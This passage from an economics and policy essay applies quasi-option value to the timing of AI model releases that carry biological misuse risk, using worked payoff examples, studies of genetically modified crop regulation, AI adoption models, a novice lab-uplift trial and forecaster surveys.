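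The factor of two comes from two opposing effects. People who expect good information can plan to consume a lot if the product is safe and little if it is not. This makes them better off on average, so they worry less about the future and consume more today. The strength of this effect depends on risk aversion. But their future consumption will also vary more, because it will depend on what they learn, and prudent people prepare for a more variable future by consuming less now. Expecting good information reduces consumption today only if the second effect is larger.

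For the common family of preferences $v(c)=c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, $A=\gamma/c$ and $P=(\gamma+1)/c$, so $P\ge 2A$ exactly when $\gamma$, called relative risk aversion, is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100. In their simulation with $\gamma$ at 0.5, better information cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot remove the toxic stock later. At $\gamma=1$, information makes no difference unless that constraint binds. At $\gamma=2$, it increases present consumption when the stock is removable, and can increase or decrease it when the stock is not.

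The factor of two is enough if the risk is small, if there are only two possible levels of damage, or if preferences belong to a somewhat broader family than the one above. Gollier and colleagues show that, outside those cases, one can construct an example in which better information leads people to take less care.

The release example still holds, because it adds up gains and losses without risk aversion and allows only two levels of use. Gollier and colleagues agree that irreversibility taken alone always favours the more flexible choice. Their result counts against the broader claim that people should use less of anything suspect in the meantime because science is advancing. A developer deciding how fast to widen hosted access faces a problem like theirs. It could accept everything Arrow and Fisher proved and still reasonably open access faster because it expects to learn more.

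### How much irreversible harm a new crop may do

These ideas have one well-developed application in biotechnology, which is genetically modified maize. *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve* reports that the need for more information was one of the main arguments for the European Union's halt on approving new modified crops. Pollen from a modified crop can spread its genes to other plants, and pests can become resistant to the toxin it makes, and both effects continue after farmers stop planting it.

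Nobody had good figures for these harms. Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, therefore turned the question round and calculated how large the irreversible harm would have to be before waiting became the better choice. Their formula for the largest tolerable harm is

$$I^*=R+\frac{W}{h}$$

$W$ is the reversible benefit, mainly higher profits, which stops if farmers give up the crop. $R$ is the irreversible benefit, such as the lasting damage avoided by spraying less pesticide. In an ordinary analysis, the hurdle rate, $h$, is 1, but here it is greater than 1 and grows with uncertainty. If $h$ is 1.7, approval makes sense only when the reversible benefits are at least 1.7 times the net irreversible costs.

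Wesseler and colleagues estimated the French benefits of maize modified to resist insects at about €62 million a year in reversible gains and €0.24 million in irreversible ones. The hurdle rate was 1.14, so France could tolerate irreversible harm of up to about €54 million a year. That is roughly 90 cents for each inhabitant but €467 for each farm household growing maize. This difference makes the decision hard for a government, because many citizens might give up 90 cents a year to avoid a doubtful risk, while each farmer would notice the loss of several hundred euros.

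The hurdle rate for herbicide-tolerant maize in the Netherlands was about 5.5, so only 18 cents of each euro of reversible benefit counted towards approval. In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens applied the same method to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet and found tolerable costs of €50 to €212 a hectare, depending on the country. They doubted the environmental damage would be that large.

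These figures are less reliable than they look. Two years before the maize paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty and the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont, 2005) estimated from field trials that insect-resistant maize for animal feed would lose French agriculture €18 million a year, with a gain of only €1 million on maize for human consumption. If the benefit is negative, approval is not worthwhile at any hurdle rate.

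The same question applies to the release example. Under an ordinary analysis, publishing is acceptable as long as the expected harm is no more than 10, the average benefit of publishing. Waiting becomes better once the expected harm exceeds 1 with perfect information, or about 2.4 with the imperfect test. Dividing 10 by these thresholds gives hurdle rates of 10 and about 4.

The hurdle rate for French maize, 1.14, was much lower partly because Wesseler and colleagues derived it from past swings in farmers' profits. Those swings reflect uncertainty about the benefits, whereas with a biological design tool most of the uncertainty is about the harm, so 1.14 would be the wrong rate for such a tool.

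The method is still useful when one side of an argument has no figure for the harm. Suppose a tool's benefits were worth $500 million and its hurdle rate were 4. The tolerable expected harm would be $125 million, and a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion epidemic would be an expected harm of $100 million. People who disagreed about publishing the tool would then know they were arguing over whether the chance was nearer one in 10,000 or one in 5,000, though they might not be able to settle that either.

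### How likely a pause must be to end

Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the year's hold in the release example becomes a permanent ban, whatever the research finds. Waiting for perfect information is then worth $9(1-q)$ and releasing now is still worth 4, so waiting is better only if

$$q<1-\frac{4}{9}\approx 0.56$$

With the imperfect test, waiting is worth $6.9(1-q)$ and the limit on $q$ falls to about 0.42. So if there is a better than even chance that the pause never ends, a developer relying on this test should publish today, even though the model has a one in ten chance of being seriously harmful.

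The limit moves sharply with the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Release now | Wait, learn the truth | Highest $q$, perfect information | Highest $q$, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.02 | Waiting is never better |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | −3 | 8 | Any | Any |

At 0.05, a one in ten risk of a permanent ban is enough to rule out waiting for the imperfect test. At 0.2, even a certain permanent ban would be better than releasing now. The probability of entrenchment therefore matters most in the middle of the table, for models that are probably safe but not comfortably so. Evidence on how long rules last, from Lewis's count of American agencies to the yearly renewal of the embryo-research ban, is too varied to establish whether a particular rule's probability of entrenchment would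 be above or below 0.42.

Anything that makes publication less final also lowers the limit. If taking down copies and fighting outbreaks would avert half of the harm after a release, releasing now is worth 7, and waiting for perfect information is better only if $q$ is below 0.22.

A restriction may also end late. Suppose the later benefits of 10 arrive as 0.5 a year forever, discounted at 5%. Waiting for perfect information would then be better than publishing now even if the restriction were certain to last about 16 years too long. With the imperfect test, the figure is about 11 years. But AI models go out of date quickly, and a five-year delay could lose as much benefit as a permanent restriction if nobody wants the model by the time the delay ends.

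### Who is waiting

Both sides of the debate over AI laws now use the language of options. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators hold a real option, the right but not the obligation to act later, and that passing a bill uses it up. His post is mostly about American state legislatures, which he thinks are rushing to close the gap between fast companies and slow government. He would have them wait to see where problems arise, and he points out that regulators already have consumer protection law, powers to recall products, and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents that bear on AI.

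Gibson and Tang (2025) start from the same theory but lean the other way in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential. They would treat regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, and they want the government to monitor the results and reopen its decisions when the evidence changes. *Radical Optionality*, a third proposal, would have governments avoid overregulating for now while they build the capacity to regulate later.

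Rinehart's waiting legislature and Gibson and Tang's cautious one each keep an option open. We can compare them by what each act would prevent other people from doing later. A legislature that passes no bill can pass one next year, so it has closed off nothing itself. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model in the meantime, the developer has ended the legislature's option to stop that release. A legislature that passes a bill keeps the developer's choice open, but the bill imposes compliance costs and might never be repealed.

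The release example can put the two on one scale. Let $s$ be the chance that the developer publishes this year if there is no law, and $k$ the sunk cost of complying with a law that imposes a one-year hold. Without the law, the result is worth 4 if the developer publishes and 9 if it waits for perfect information, or $9-5s$ on average. With the law, it is worth $9(1-q)-k$. The law is better if

$$5s>9q+k$$

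Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and there is a one in five chance of the hold becoming permanent. The right-hand side is then 2.3, and the law is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 46% likely to publish without it. Rinehart is right and the law only adds costs if the developer already hosts its models and intends to keep doing so. But if the developer is preparing to upload its weights, the legislature gives up the choice by waiting.

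Rinehart's existing tools also work much better on some harms than on others. A court can order a company to change a hosted hiring system that discriminates, but product recall powers cannot retrieve model weights from private computers. Rinehart says detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Detection helps doctors contain an outbreak, but in the release example it would have to avert more than five sixths of the harm to make up for publishing early.

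Gibson and Tang's position also has a weakness. A rule that a government intends to abandon if the evidence changes has little option value unless the government would actually abandon it, and officials who fear blame for the next outbreak will find reasons not to. Their argument needs $q$ in the formula to be small, and calling a regulation an option does not make it smaller. The same theory would also count against a law that barred states from regulating AI for ten years, since that closes off choices as surely as a ban without an end date.

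They also disagree about where information will come from. Rinehart expects problems to emerge as people use the technology, while a legislature that imposes a hold expects research to find them first. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for delaying AI depends heavily on which of these is true, and that learning from use generally favours faster adoption. That argument is stronger for hosted models than for published weights, which the developer cannot withdraw when it learns of a problem.

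## Whether waiting teaches anything, and when to stop

A year's delay has quasi-option value only if somebody learns something useful in that time. In the release example, publishing at once is worth 4, while waiting is worth 3 if the developer learns nothing and 9 if it learns the truth. Most research falls between these two cases because it may or may not produce an answer in time.

Suppose there is a chance $\pi$ that the year's research shows whether the model is harmful, and that otherwise it shows nothing. Waiting is then worth $3+6\pi$, which is more than 4 only if $\pi$ is greater than one sixth. If the research can deliver only the imperfect test, waiting is worth $3+3.9\pi$, and $\pi$ has to be greater than about 26%. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even if the research will probably show nothing, but somebody has to do the research. If nobody runs any tests during the pause,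 $\pi$ is zero and waiting is worth only 3.

### Information that only use can provide

Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn more about the forest whether or not anyone cut it down. Freeman objected in 1984 that people sometimes learn about a project's consequences only by starting it. In those cases people learn nothing by waiting, and the prospect of learning is a reason to begin. Fisher and Hanemann agreed in their 1985 reply that this strengthens the case for some development. They added that how much it matters depends on whether people can get the information in any other way, and on how much development that requires.

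Their example of learning by doing is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They thought such cases were unusual in disputes about wild land, where the main uncertainty is about environmental damage. The maker of a biological design tool is uncertain about both the benefits and the harm. It has to let some vaccine researchers use the tool to find out how much it helps them, but it can test whether the tool would help a novice make a virus by recruiting novices and setting them harmless tasks that need similar skills.

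Freeman also assumed that any development at all, however small, reveals everything. If so, a small trial is very attractive. Suppose that in the release example the developer can put a tenth of the technology into use for a year, and that this reveals whether the model is harmful. The trial brings a tenth of the first year's gain. In the nine cases out of ten where the model is harmless, the developer then releases the rest and gains 10. In the remaining case, the tenth already in use does a tenth of the harm. The trial is worth

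$$0.1+0.9\times 10-0.1\times 6=8.5$$

compared with 4 for full release and 3 for waiting without learning.

But a small trial could easily miss the danger. If only one person in the world would use the model to start an epidemic, a trial open to a tenth of users will probably leave that person out. Suppose instead that the chance of discovering a harmful model during the year equals the share released, $x$. The value is then

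$$x+9-6(1-x)-6x^2=3+7x-6x^2$$

Here $6(1-x)$ is the expected harm when the trial misses the danger and the developer then releases everything, and $6x^2$ is the expected harm from the share already in use when the trial finds it. Releasing a tenth is now worth only 3.64, less than full release. The best share is seven twelfths, which is worth about 5.04. Fisher and Hanemann likewise concluded that the right amount of development depends on how quickly further steps stop yielding new information.

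These calculations assume that the developer can release part of the technology. It can do this with hosted access, by admitting a tenth of the applicants or switching on some of the model's abilities, but not with open weights, where $x$ is either 0 or 1. Freeman's objection is therefore a better argument for hosted trials than for publishing the weights. But a hosted trial shows what people do with the developer's filters in place, not what they would do after removing them.

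### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have built both kinds of learning into models of AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back and go on doing damage.

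People in this model learn as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate, so each year without one makes it a little less likely that one is coming at all. Neither the disaster's arrival nor the learning depends on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption of a new technology should begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, spread slowly, and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their numerical illustration, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, the average wait if one is coming is 20 years, and half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. A more productive technology calls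 for slower adoption because its misuse would do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits keep growing quickly. Private firms adopt too fast in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

The 40 and 60 years come from assumptions, including a 20% probability, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI. They say such figures are hugely uncertain.

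Gans uses a simpler model with two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$ and, if the technology is harmful, does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The technology is harmful with probability $\mu$. If it is, the chance that people find out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so they learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

If people can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

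$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the value of continuing if no harm has appeared. Suppose that $d$ is five times $b$ and $\delta$ is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 20%. A planner who learns from use should adopt at any chance up to about 32%, accepting an expected loss at first in order to find out. Gans's draft prints a formula that gives a higher limit, but 32% is what follows from the payoff above.

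Gans compares the results with a version in which laboratories find the harm even if no one adopts the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption.

| Source of information | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if averages favour adoption; otherwise faster or unchanged |
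| Learning by waiting | Unchanged | Slower if averages favour adoption; otherwise unchanged |

The same thing happens in the release example when the chance of discovery equals the share released. At a 0.1 chance of harm, a planner relying on averages would release everything, but the prospect of learning lowers the best share to about 58%. At 0.16, the same planner would release nothing, because full release is worth −0.2. But releasing about 55% is worth 1.7, because the developer can stop there if harm appears.

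In both models, a planner inclined to adopt should slow down when adoption is irreversible. The models differ for a planner inclined to refuse. In Gans's model, this planner's best choice may be to adopt a little to learn, whereas under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption the planner can learn just as much without adopting anything.

Neither assumption fits epidemics well. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster is equally likely whether or not people use the technology, but nobody can misuse a model that nobody has. They defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use, and they suggest that later work should let early adoption speed up learning or add to the risk. Gans assumes that harm becomes visible while there is still time to limit it, which is reasonable for the harms he has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation.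 In an epidemic, most of the loss could already have happened by the time the first clear signal appears.

Gans accepts that testing before release works well for physical products such as drugs, but thinks it works less well when the outcome depends on how people respond, as with AI in schools. The risk of biological misuse depends on both physical results and human behavior. A laboratory can test whether a model's advice works for a novice, but not how many people would want to use it for an attack.

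### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one large test of this kind, run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants were 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

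The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone got goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. Together they stood in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

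Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

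So few people finished that the trial's estimate of the effect is very imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large hindrance and a large benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

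The trial should therefore change a reader's beliefs only a little. Suppose a reader initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it made no difference. The trial would give a non-significant result about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference. Knowing only that the result was not significant, the reader should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

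Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, the core three and two others, in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that AI gave a modest benefit, and that an average effect above 2.6 times is unlikely.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, shows what such a result might mean for the risk of an epidemic. In its example, AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and a separate study finds that AI helps significantly with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Applying the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval to the 6.6%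 success rate without AI gives a rate of about 17% with AI, almost eleven points higher. The trial therefore does not quite rule out a ten-point effect, although its tasks were easier than making influenza.

The participants also had a laboratory, supplies and legal cover, which an attacker would have to find. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and an attacker might practise for longer.

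### What forecasters expected and what happened

Another way to learn is to ask experts how worried they are and which discoveries would change their minds. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

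Models have since reached that milestone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of the best human virologists. Individual experts had averaged 22% on the parts they took, and novices with AI help scored 28%.

Taken literally, the 2025 forecast now implies a yearly risk of about 1.5%. Forecasters in a later survey gave much lower figures. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the same institute asked 77 people to predict the result of the novice trial before it was known. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.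 Virologists were furthest from the true figures, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters closest, at 8% and 16%.

Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel was different from the one in the 2025 study, and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, so the figures do not show that the 2025 experts changed their minds. But they suggest that a high score on a written test is weaker evidence of danger than the 2025 forecasts implied.

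Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. The median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded, against 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A single trial could therefore raise the median severalfold, but the forecasters' estimates differed by much more than that. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

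### The models changed before the results appeared

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models during the trial, and the participants used them for its final weeks. The companies had replaced the systems described in the paper by the time it was published.

How much the trial tells us about today's risk depends on why the AI group did not do better. One explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND Corporation found another possible explanation in transcripts of the participants' conversations. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices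 in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, the trial is a poor guide to what they could do now, but it is still informative if the obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

Computer-based studies suggest that the models' advice is no longer the main limit. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based biology tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, also on computer-based tasks. Two older experiments, by OpenAI with GPT-4 and by RAND, found that AI gave no significant help with planning an attack. The gains on digital tasks are large and recent, but nobody has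 yet shown how much they carry over to laboratory work.

Developers have also begun running trials before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. The participants did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, which is a firm conclusion to draw from a small sample with one extreme result. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

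Waiting therefore produces information about biological risk, but the information is late and often concerns the previous generation of models. A developer holding back a finished model avoids part of this problem because it can test that model. The test results will still become outdated as people build better tools around the model and get better at using it.

### Why quiet years teach little

It is tempting to treat the absence of attacks as evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model already in use is dangerous, and that a dangerous model brings a 2% chance of an attack each year. After one year without an attack, the chance that it is dangerous is

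$$\frac{0.1\times 0.98}{0.1\times 0.98+0.9}\approx 0.098$$

or 9.8%. After ten quiet years it is still 8.3%. The release example needs a chance of harm below about 1.7% before publishing is better than waiting for perfect information, and it would take about 93 quiet years to get there. A single pass on the imperfect test lowers the chance from 10% to 2.4%, as much as about 74 quiet years would.

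A year without harm is stronger evidence of safety when a harmful model would cause harm often. If a harmful model had a 90% chance of causing a visible wave of fraud within a year, a year without one would lower the probability that the model is harmful from 10% to about 1.1%. Gans's case for learning by doing is strong for harms like fraud but weak for epidemics, where few people would attempt an attack and most of them would fail.

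A year without incident provides no evidence about a model the developer is holding back, since nobody outside has had the chance to misuse it. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, confidence in the technology grows whether or not anyone uses it. Even so, in their illustration, a 20% chance of disaster is still 8.4% after 20 years without one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that this slow growth in confidence can be dangerous when a developer gains more from its technology, or suffers less from its harms, than society does. If the harms are rare and extreme (one of their examples is a pandemic caused by biotechnology), each period without a disaster can leave the developer just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same beliefs would prefer to stop. They recommend a hard limit on development, which the regulator moves only as its own evidence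 changes.

### When to stop waiting

A developer should wait another year only if it expects to gain more from the next year's information than it loses from the delay. In the release example the delay costs 1. If the chance of harm is $p$, and low enough that the developer would publish without a further test, the imperfect test is worth its year only if

$$48p-(1-p)>1$$

The first term is the harm the test prevents, and the second is the benefit lost to false alarms. The condition holds when $p$ is above about 4.1%.

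At the start, $p$ is 10% and the test is worth waiting for. If the model passes, $p$ falls to 2.4%. A second test of the same quality is then worth only 0.18, less than the loss of 1 from the delay, so the developer should publish. The table shows the values at each point, excluding the year that has already passed.

| Result so far | Chance of harm | Publish now | Wait for one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
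| No test yet | 10% | 4 | 6.9 |
| One pass | 2.4% | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| One flag | 47% | −21.9 | 0 |

The figure of 0.18 holds only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the second test repeats the first, it will probably miss the same dangerous models and be worth even less. A test that caught 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would be worth 0.89, still less than the loss from the delay. A perfect test would be worth 1.45, so the developer should wait for it.

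A model that has passed its tests may still be dangerous, but a developer that insisted on certainty would never publish one. It would lose more by withholding the many harmless models that pass than by publishing the few dangerous ones.

After a flag, one further pass would bring the chance of harm back only to about 17%. The developer would still withhold the model, so a single extra test is worthless. Two passes in a row would bring the chance down to 4.2%, and publishing would then be worthwhile. The prospect of two further tests is worth about 3.2, before subtracting the cost of running them. Waiting loses nothing here, because the developer would not be publishing anyway, so it should stop testing sooner when the evidence is good than when it is bad.

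Research may also produce no result, and a failed year is evidence that further research is less likely to succeed. A developer that ignores this could argue after every failure that one more year might settle the question, since the chance of harm is still 10%. Suppose the developer starts with an even chance that scientists can answer the question at all, and a 50% chance each year of getting the answer if they can. The chance of an answer is 25% in the first year, one sixth (about 17%) after one failure and 10% after two. Waiting for perfect information is worthwhile only if that chance is above one sixth, so the developer should be indifferent to waiting after one failure and should stop after two.

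The developer should therefore decide before the year begins which result would lead it to publish, and what it will do if there is no result. The countries that kept postponing the destruction of the smallpox virus never settled either point.

### Time to build defences

A delay can also give people time to prepare. They can expand vaccine factories, get more DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and set up surveillance that finds outbreaks sooner. These measures lower the loss from a harmful model even if nobody learns anything about the model, so an analyst should count this benefit separately from quasi-option value.

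If a year's work on defences cuts the loss in the release example from 60 to 30, a developer that waits and learns nothing gets 9 − 3 = 6, compared with 4 from publishing now. This comparison overstates the value of waiting, because defences also protect people against models already published. The delay prevents only the harm that would have happened before the defences were ready.

If the model has a 10% chance of being harmful and a delay loses 1 unit of value, waiting for defences is worthwhile only if it averts more than 10 units of harm. If the 60 units of harm would come evenly over twenty years, and defences halve the harm, a year's delay averts only 1.5 units. If attackers would hurry, so that 25 of the 60 units came in the unprotected year, the delay averts 12.5 units, which is enough to justify it. The argument for delaying to build defences therefore holds only if much of the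 harm would come early or people would not build the defences without the delay.

Defences may still do more good than further tests. Longterm Wiki, summarising the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, reports that DNA-order screening together with safeguards on AI models could bring the risk from 1.5% almost back to its original 0.3%. The novice trial moved the median forecast by only 0.1 percentage points. The estimates for defences are opinions about hypothetical measures, though, and part of the reduction would depend on developers hosting their models, because users can strip the safeguards from a model with open weights.

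Time spent building defences also reduces the value of time spent learning. If defences cut the loss to 30, the quasi-option value of perfect information falls from 6 to 3, because a mistake would do less damage. In Gans's model, too, a planner who intends to invest more in limiting harm has less need to learn.

The value of time for defence depends on how much protection people can build in a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this problem for loss of human control over advanced AI. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and delay development by no more than a year. Safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. With all of a company's computing power, this takes at least 17.2 months at the expected pace, and the regulator allows 30 months in all. If research is less than 57%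 as productive as expected, no policy can keep both promises. Gan takes the expected pace from other people's judgments because nobody has measured it. Work on vaccines or DNA screening would need its own estimate.

A government can measure some of this progress during the delay, for example by counting the DNA suppliers that check their orders or timing how quickly health services detect a simulated outbreak. If these figures do not improve, a longer delay will not make anyone safer. A developer can speed up the work by giving vaccine makers hosted access to the model before anyone else.

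## When other developers release first

Arrow and Fisher's planner controls the whole forest, so if the planner leaves it alone this year, it will still be standing next year. A developer that holds back a model's weights controls only its own model, and a government controls only the developers within its reach. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, as Commey points out, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Another developer may therefore release weights, which nobody can recall, while the first is still waiting for information.

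### A rival's release and the value of waiting

Let $s$ now be the chance that another developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model before the year in the release example ends. An equivalent model brings the same benefits and does the same harm, so it is dangerous exactly when the original is.

If the substitute appears, the year's research comes too late to prevent anything. The outcome is worth 9 − 6 = 3, as if the developer had waited and learned nothing. If no substitute appears, waiting for perfect information is worth 9 as before. On average, waiting is worth

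$$9(1-s)+3s=9-6s$$

The quasi-option value is $6(1-s)$. Releasing now is still worth 4, so waiting is better only if $s$ is below about 0.83. With the imperfect test, waiting is worth $6.9-3.9s$, and the limit falls to about 0.74.

A rival matters more when the model is more likely to be safe. At a 5% chance of harm, even perfect information justifies waiting only if $s$ is below two thirds. At a 2% chance, $s$ must be below about 0.17.

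Even when each rival developer is unlikely to release an equivalent model, the chance that at least one will can be high. If seven developers each have a one in five chance of publishing such a model within the year, and decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 79%, which is high enough that waiting for the imperfect test is not worthwhile. With nine such developers the chance is 87%, and waiting for perfect information is not worthwhile either.

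These limits assume that the rival publishes at the end of the year, so people lose a full year of benefits. If it publishes halfway through, people lose only half of those benefits, and the limit for perfect information rises to about 0.91. If it publishes the day after the developer decides to wait, people lose almost nothing from the wait, and waiting is never worse than releasing. The developer may still prefer to release, because it may lose customers to the rival.

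A rival's model may be similar to the developer's but less dangerous. Suppose the rival's model could do only half the harm, and the developer would release its own model after the research if the research showed it was harmless. Waiting for perfect information would then be worth $9-3s$, which is at least 6. Someone who argues that a dangerous capability will soon be public anyway has to show that the substitute matches the model in the respects that make it dangerous.

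### Who withholding delays

A substitute does not have to be public. A state agency might steal weights, buy access to a hosted model through an intermediary, or distil that model by training its own on the hosted model's answers. Commey's preprint distinguishes three groups with different chances of getting a substitute: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who act only when access is easy, and defenders spread across many organisations.

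In Commey's model, a group that faces a restriction finds a substitute at a constant average rate $\lambda$, so its chance of having one after $t$ years is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers hardly ever find a substitute. The table shows what these rates imply after a year.

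| Group | Chance of having a substitute despite the restriction | Extra chance of access from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 100 points |

On these figures, a restriction keeps the capability from more defenders than sophisticated attackers, but also from almost all opportunists. The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than those attackers do, or if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence. With substitution rates of 0.2 for the attackers and 1.5 for the defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders.

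Commey's evidence is about cybersecurity. In biology, much of the worry about chatbots concerns novices and lone actors, who resemble Commey's opportunists. They are unlikely to steal weights or distil a model, but they can download one. If most of the danger comes from them, $s$ should count only substitutes anyone can get. Suppose half the expected harm in the release example comes from sophisticated groups, which have a 90% chance of finding a substitute within the year, and half from novices, who have a 30% chance. Waiting for perfect information then avoids 2.4 units of harm, which is 60% less than before but still more than the 1 unit people lose from the delay.

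The defender-first window helps only if the selected defenders finish building protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release. At Commey's baseline rates, where defenders need about five months on average, they have about a 70% chance of doing this within a one-year window. If the average were two years, which is closer to the pace of vaccine development, the chance would fall to about 26%.

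### A ranking that depends on the assumptions

To compare policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time and subtracts a separate charge for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights:

$$W(r)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b_r(t)-H_r(t)\,]\,dt-I_r$$

Here $r$ is the release policy, $b_r$ its benefits, $H_r$ the expected harm, $\rho$ the discount rate and $I_r$ the one-time charge. The baseline charge is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for open weights with minimal restrictions and 0 for controlled access. Commey also tries positive charges for controlled access, because a break-in at the provider or a government's abuse of its control could also do lasting damage.

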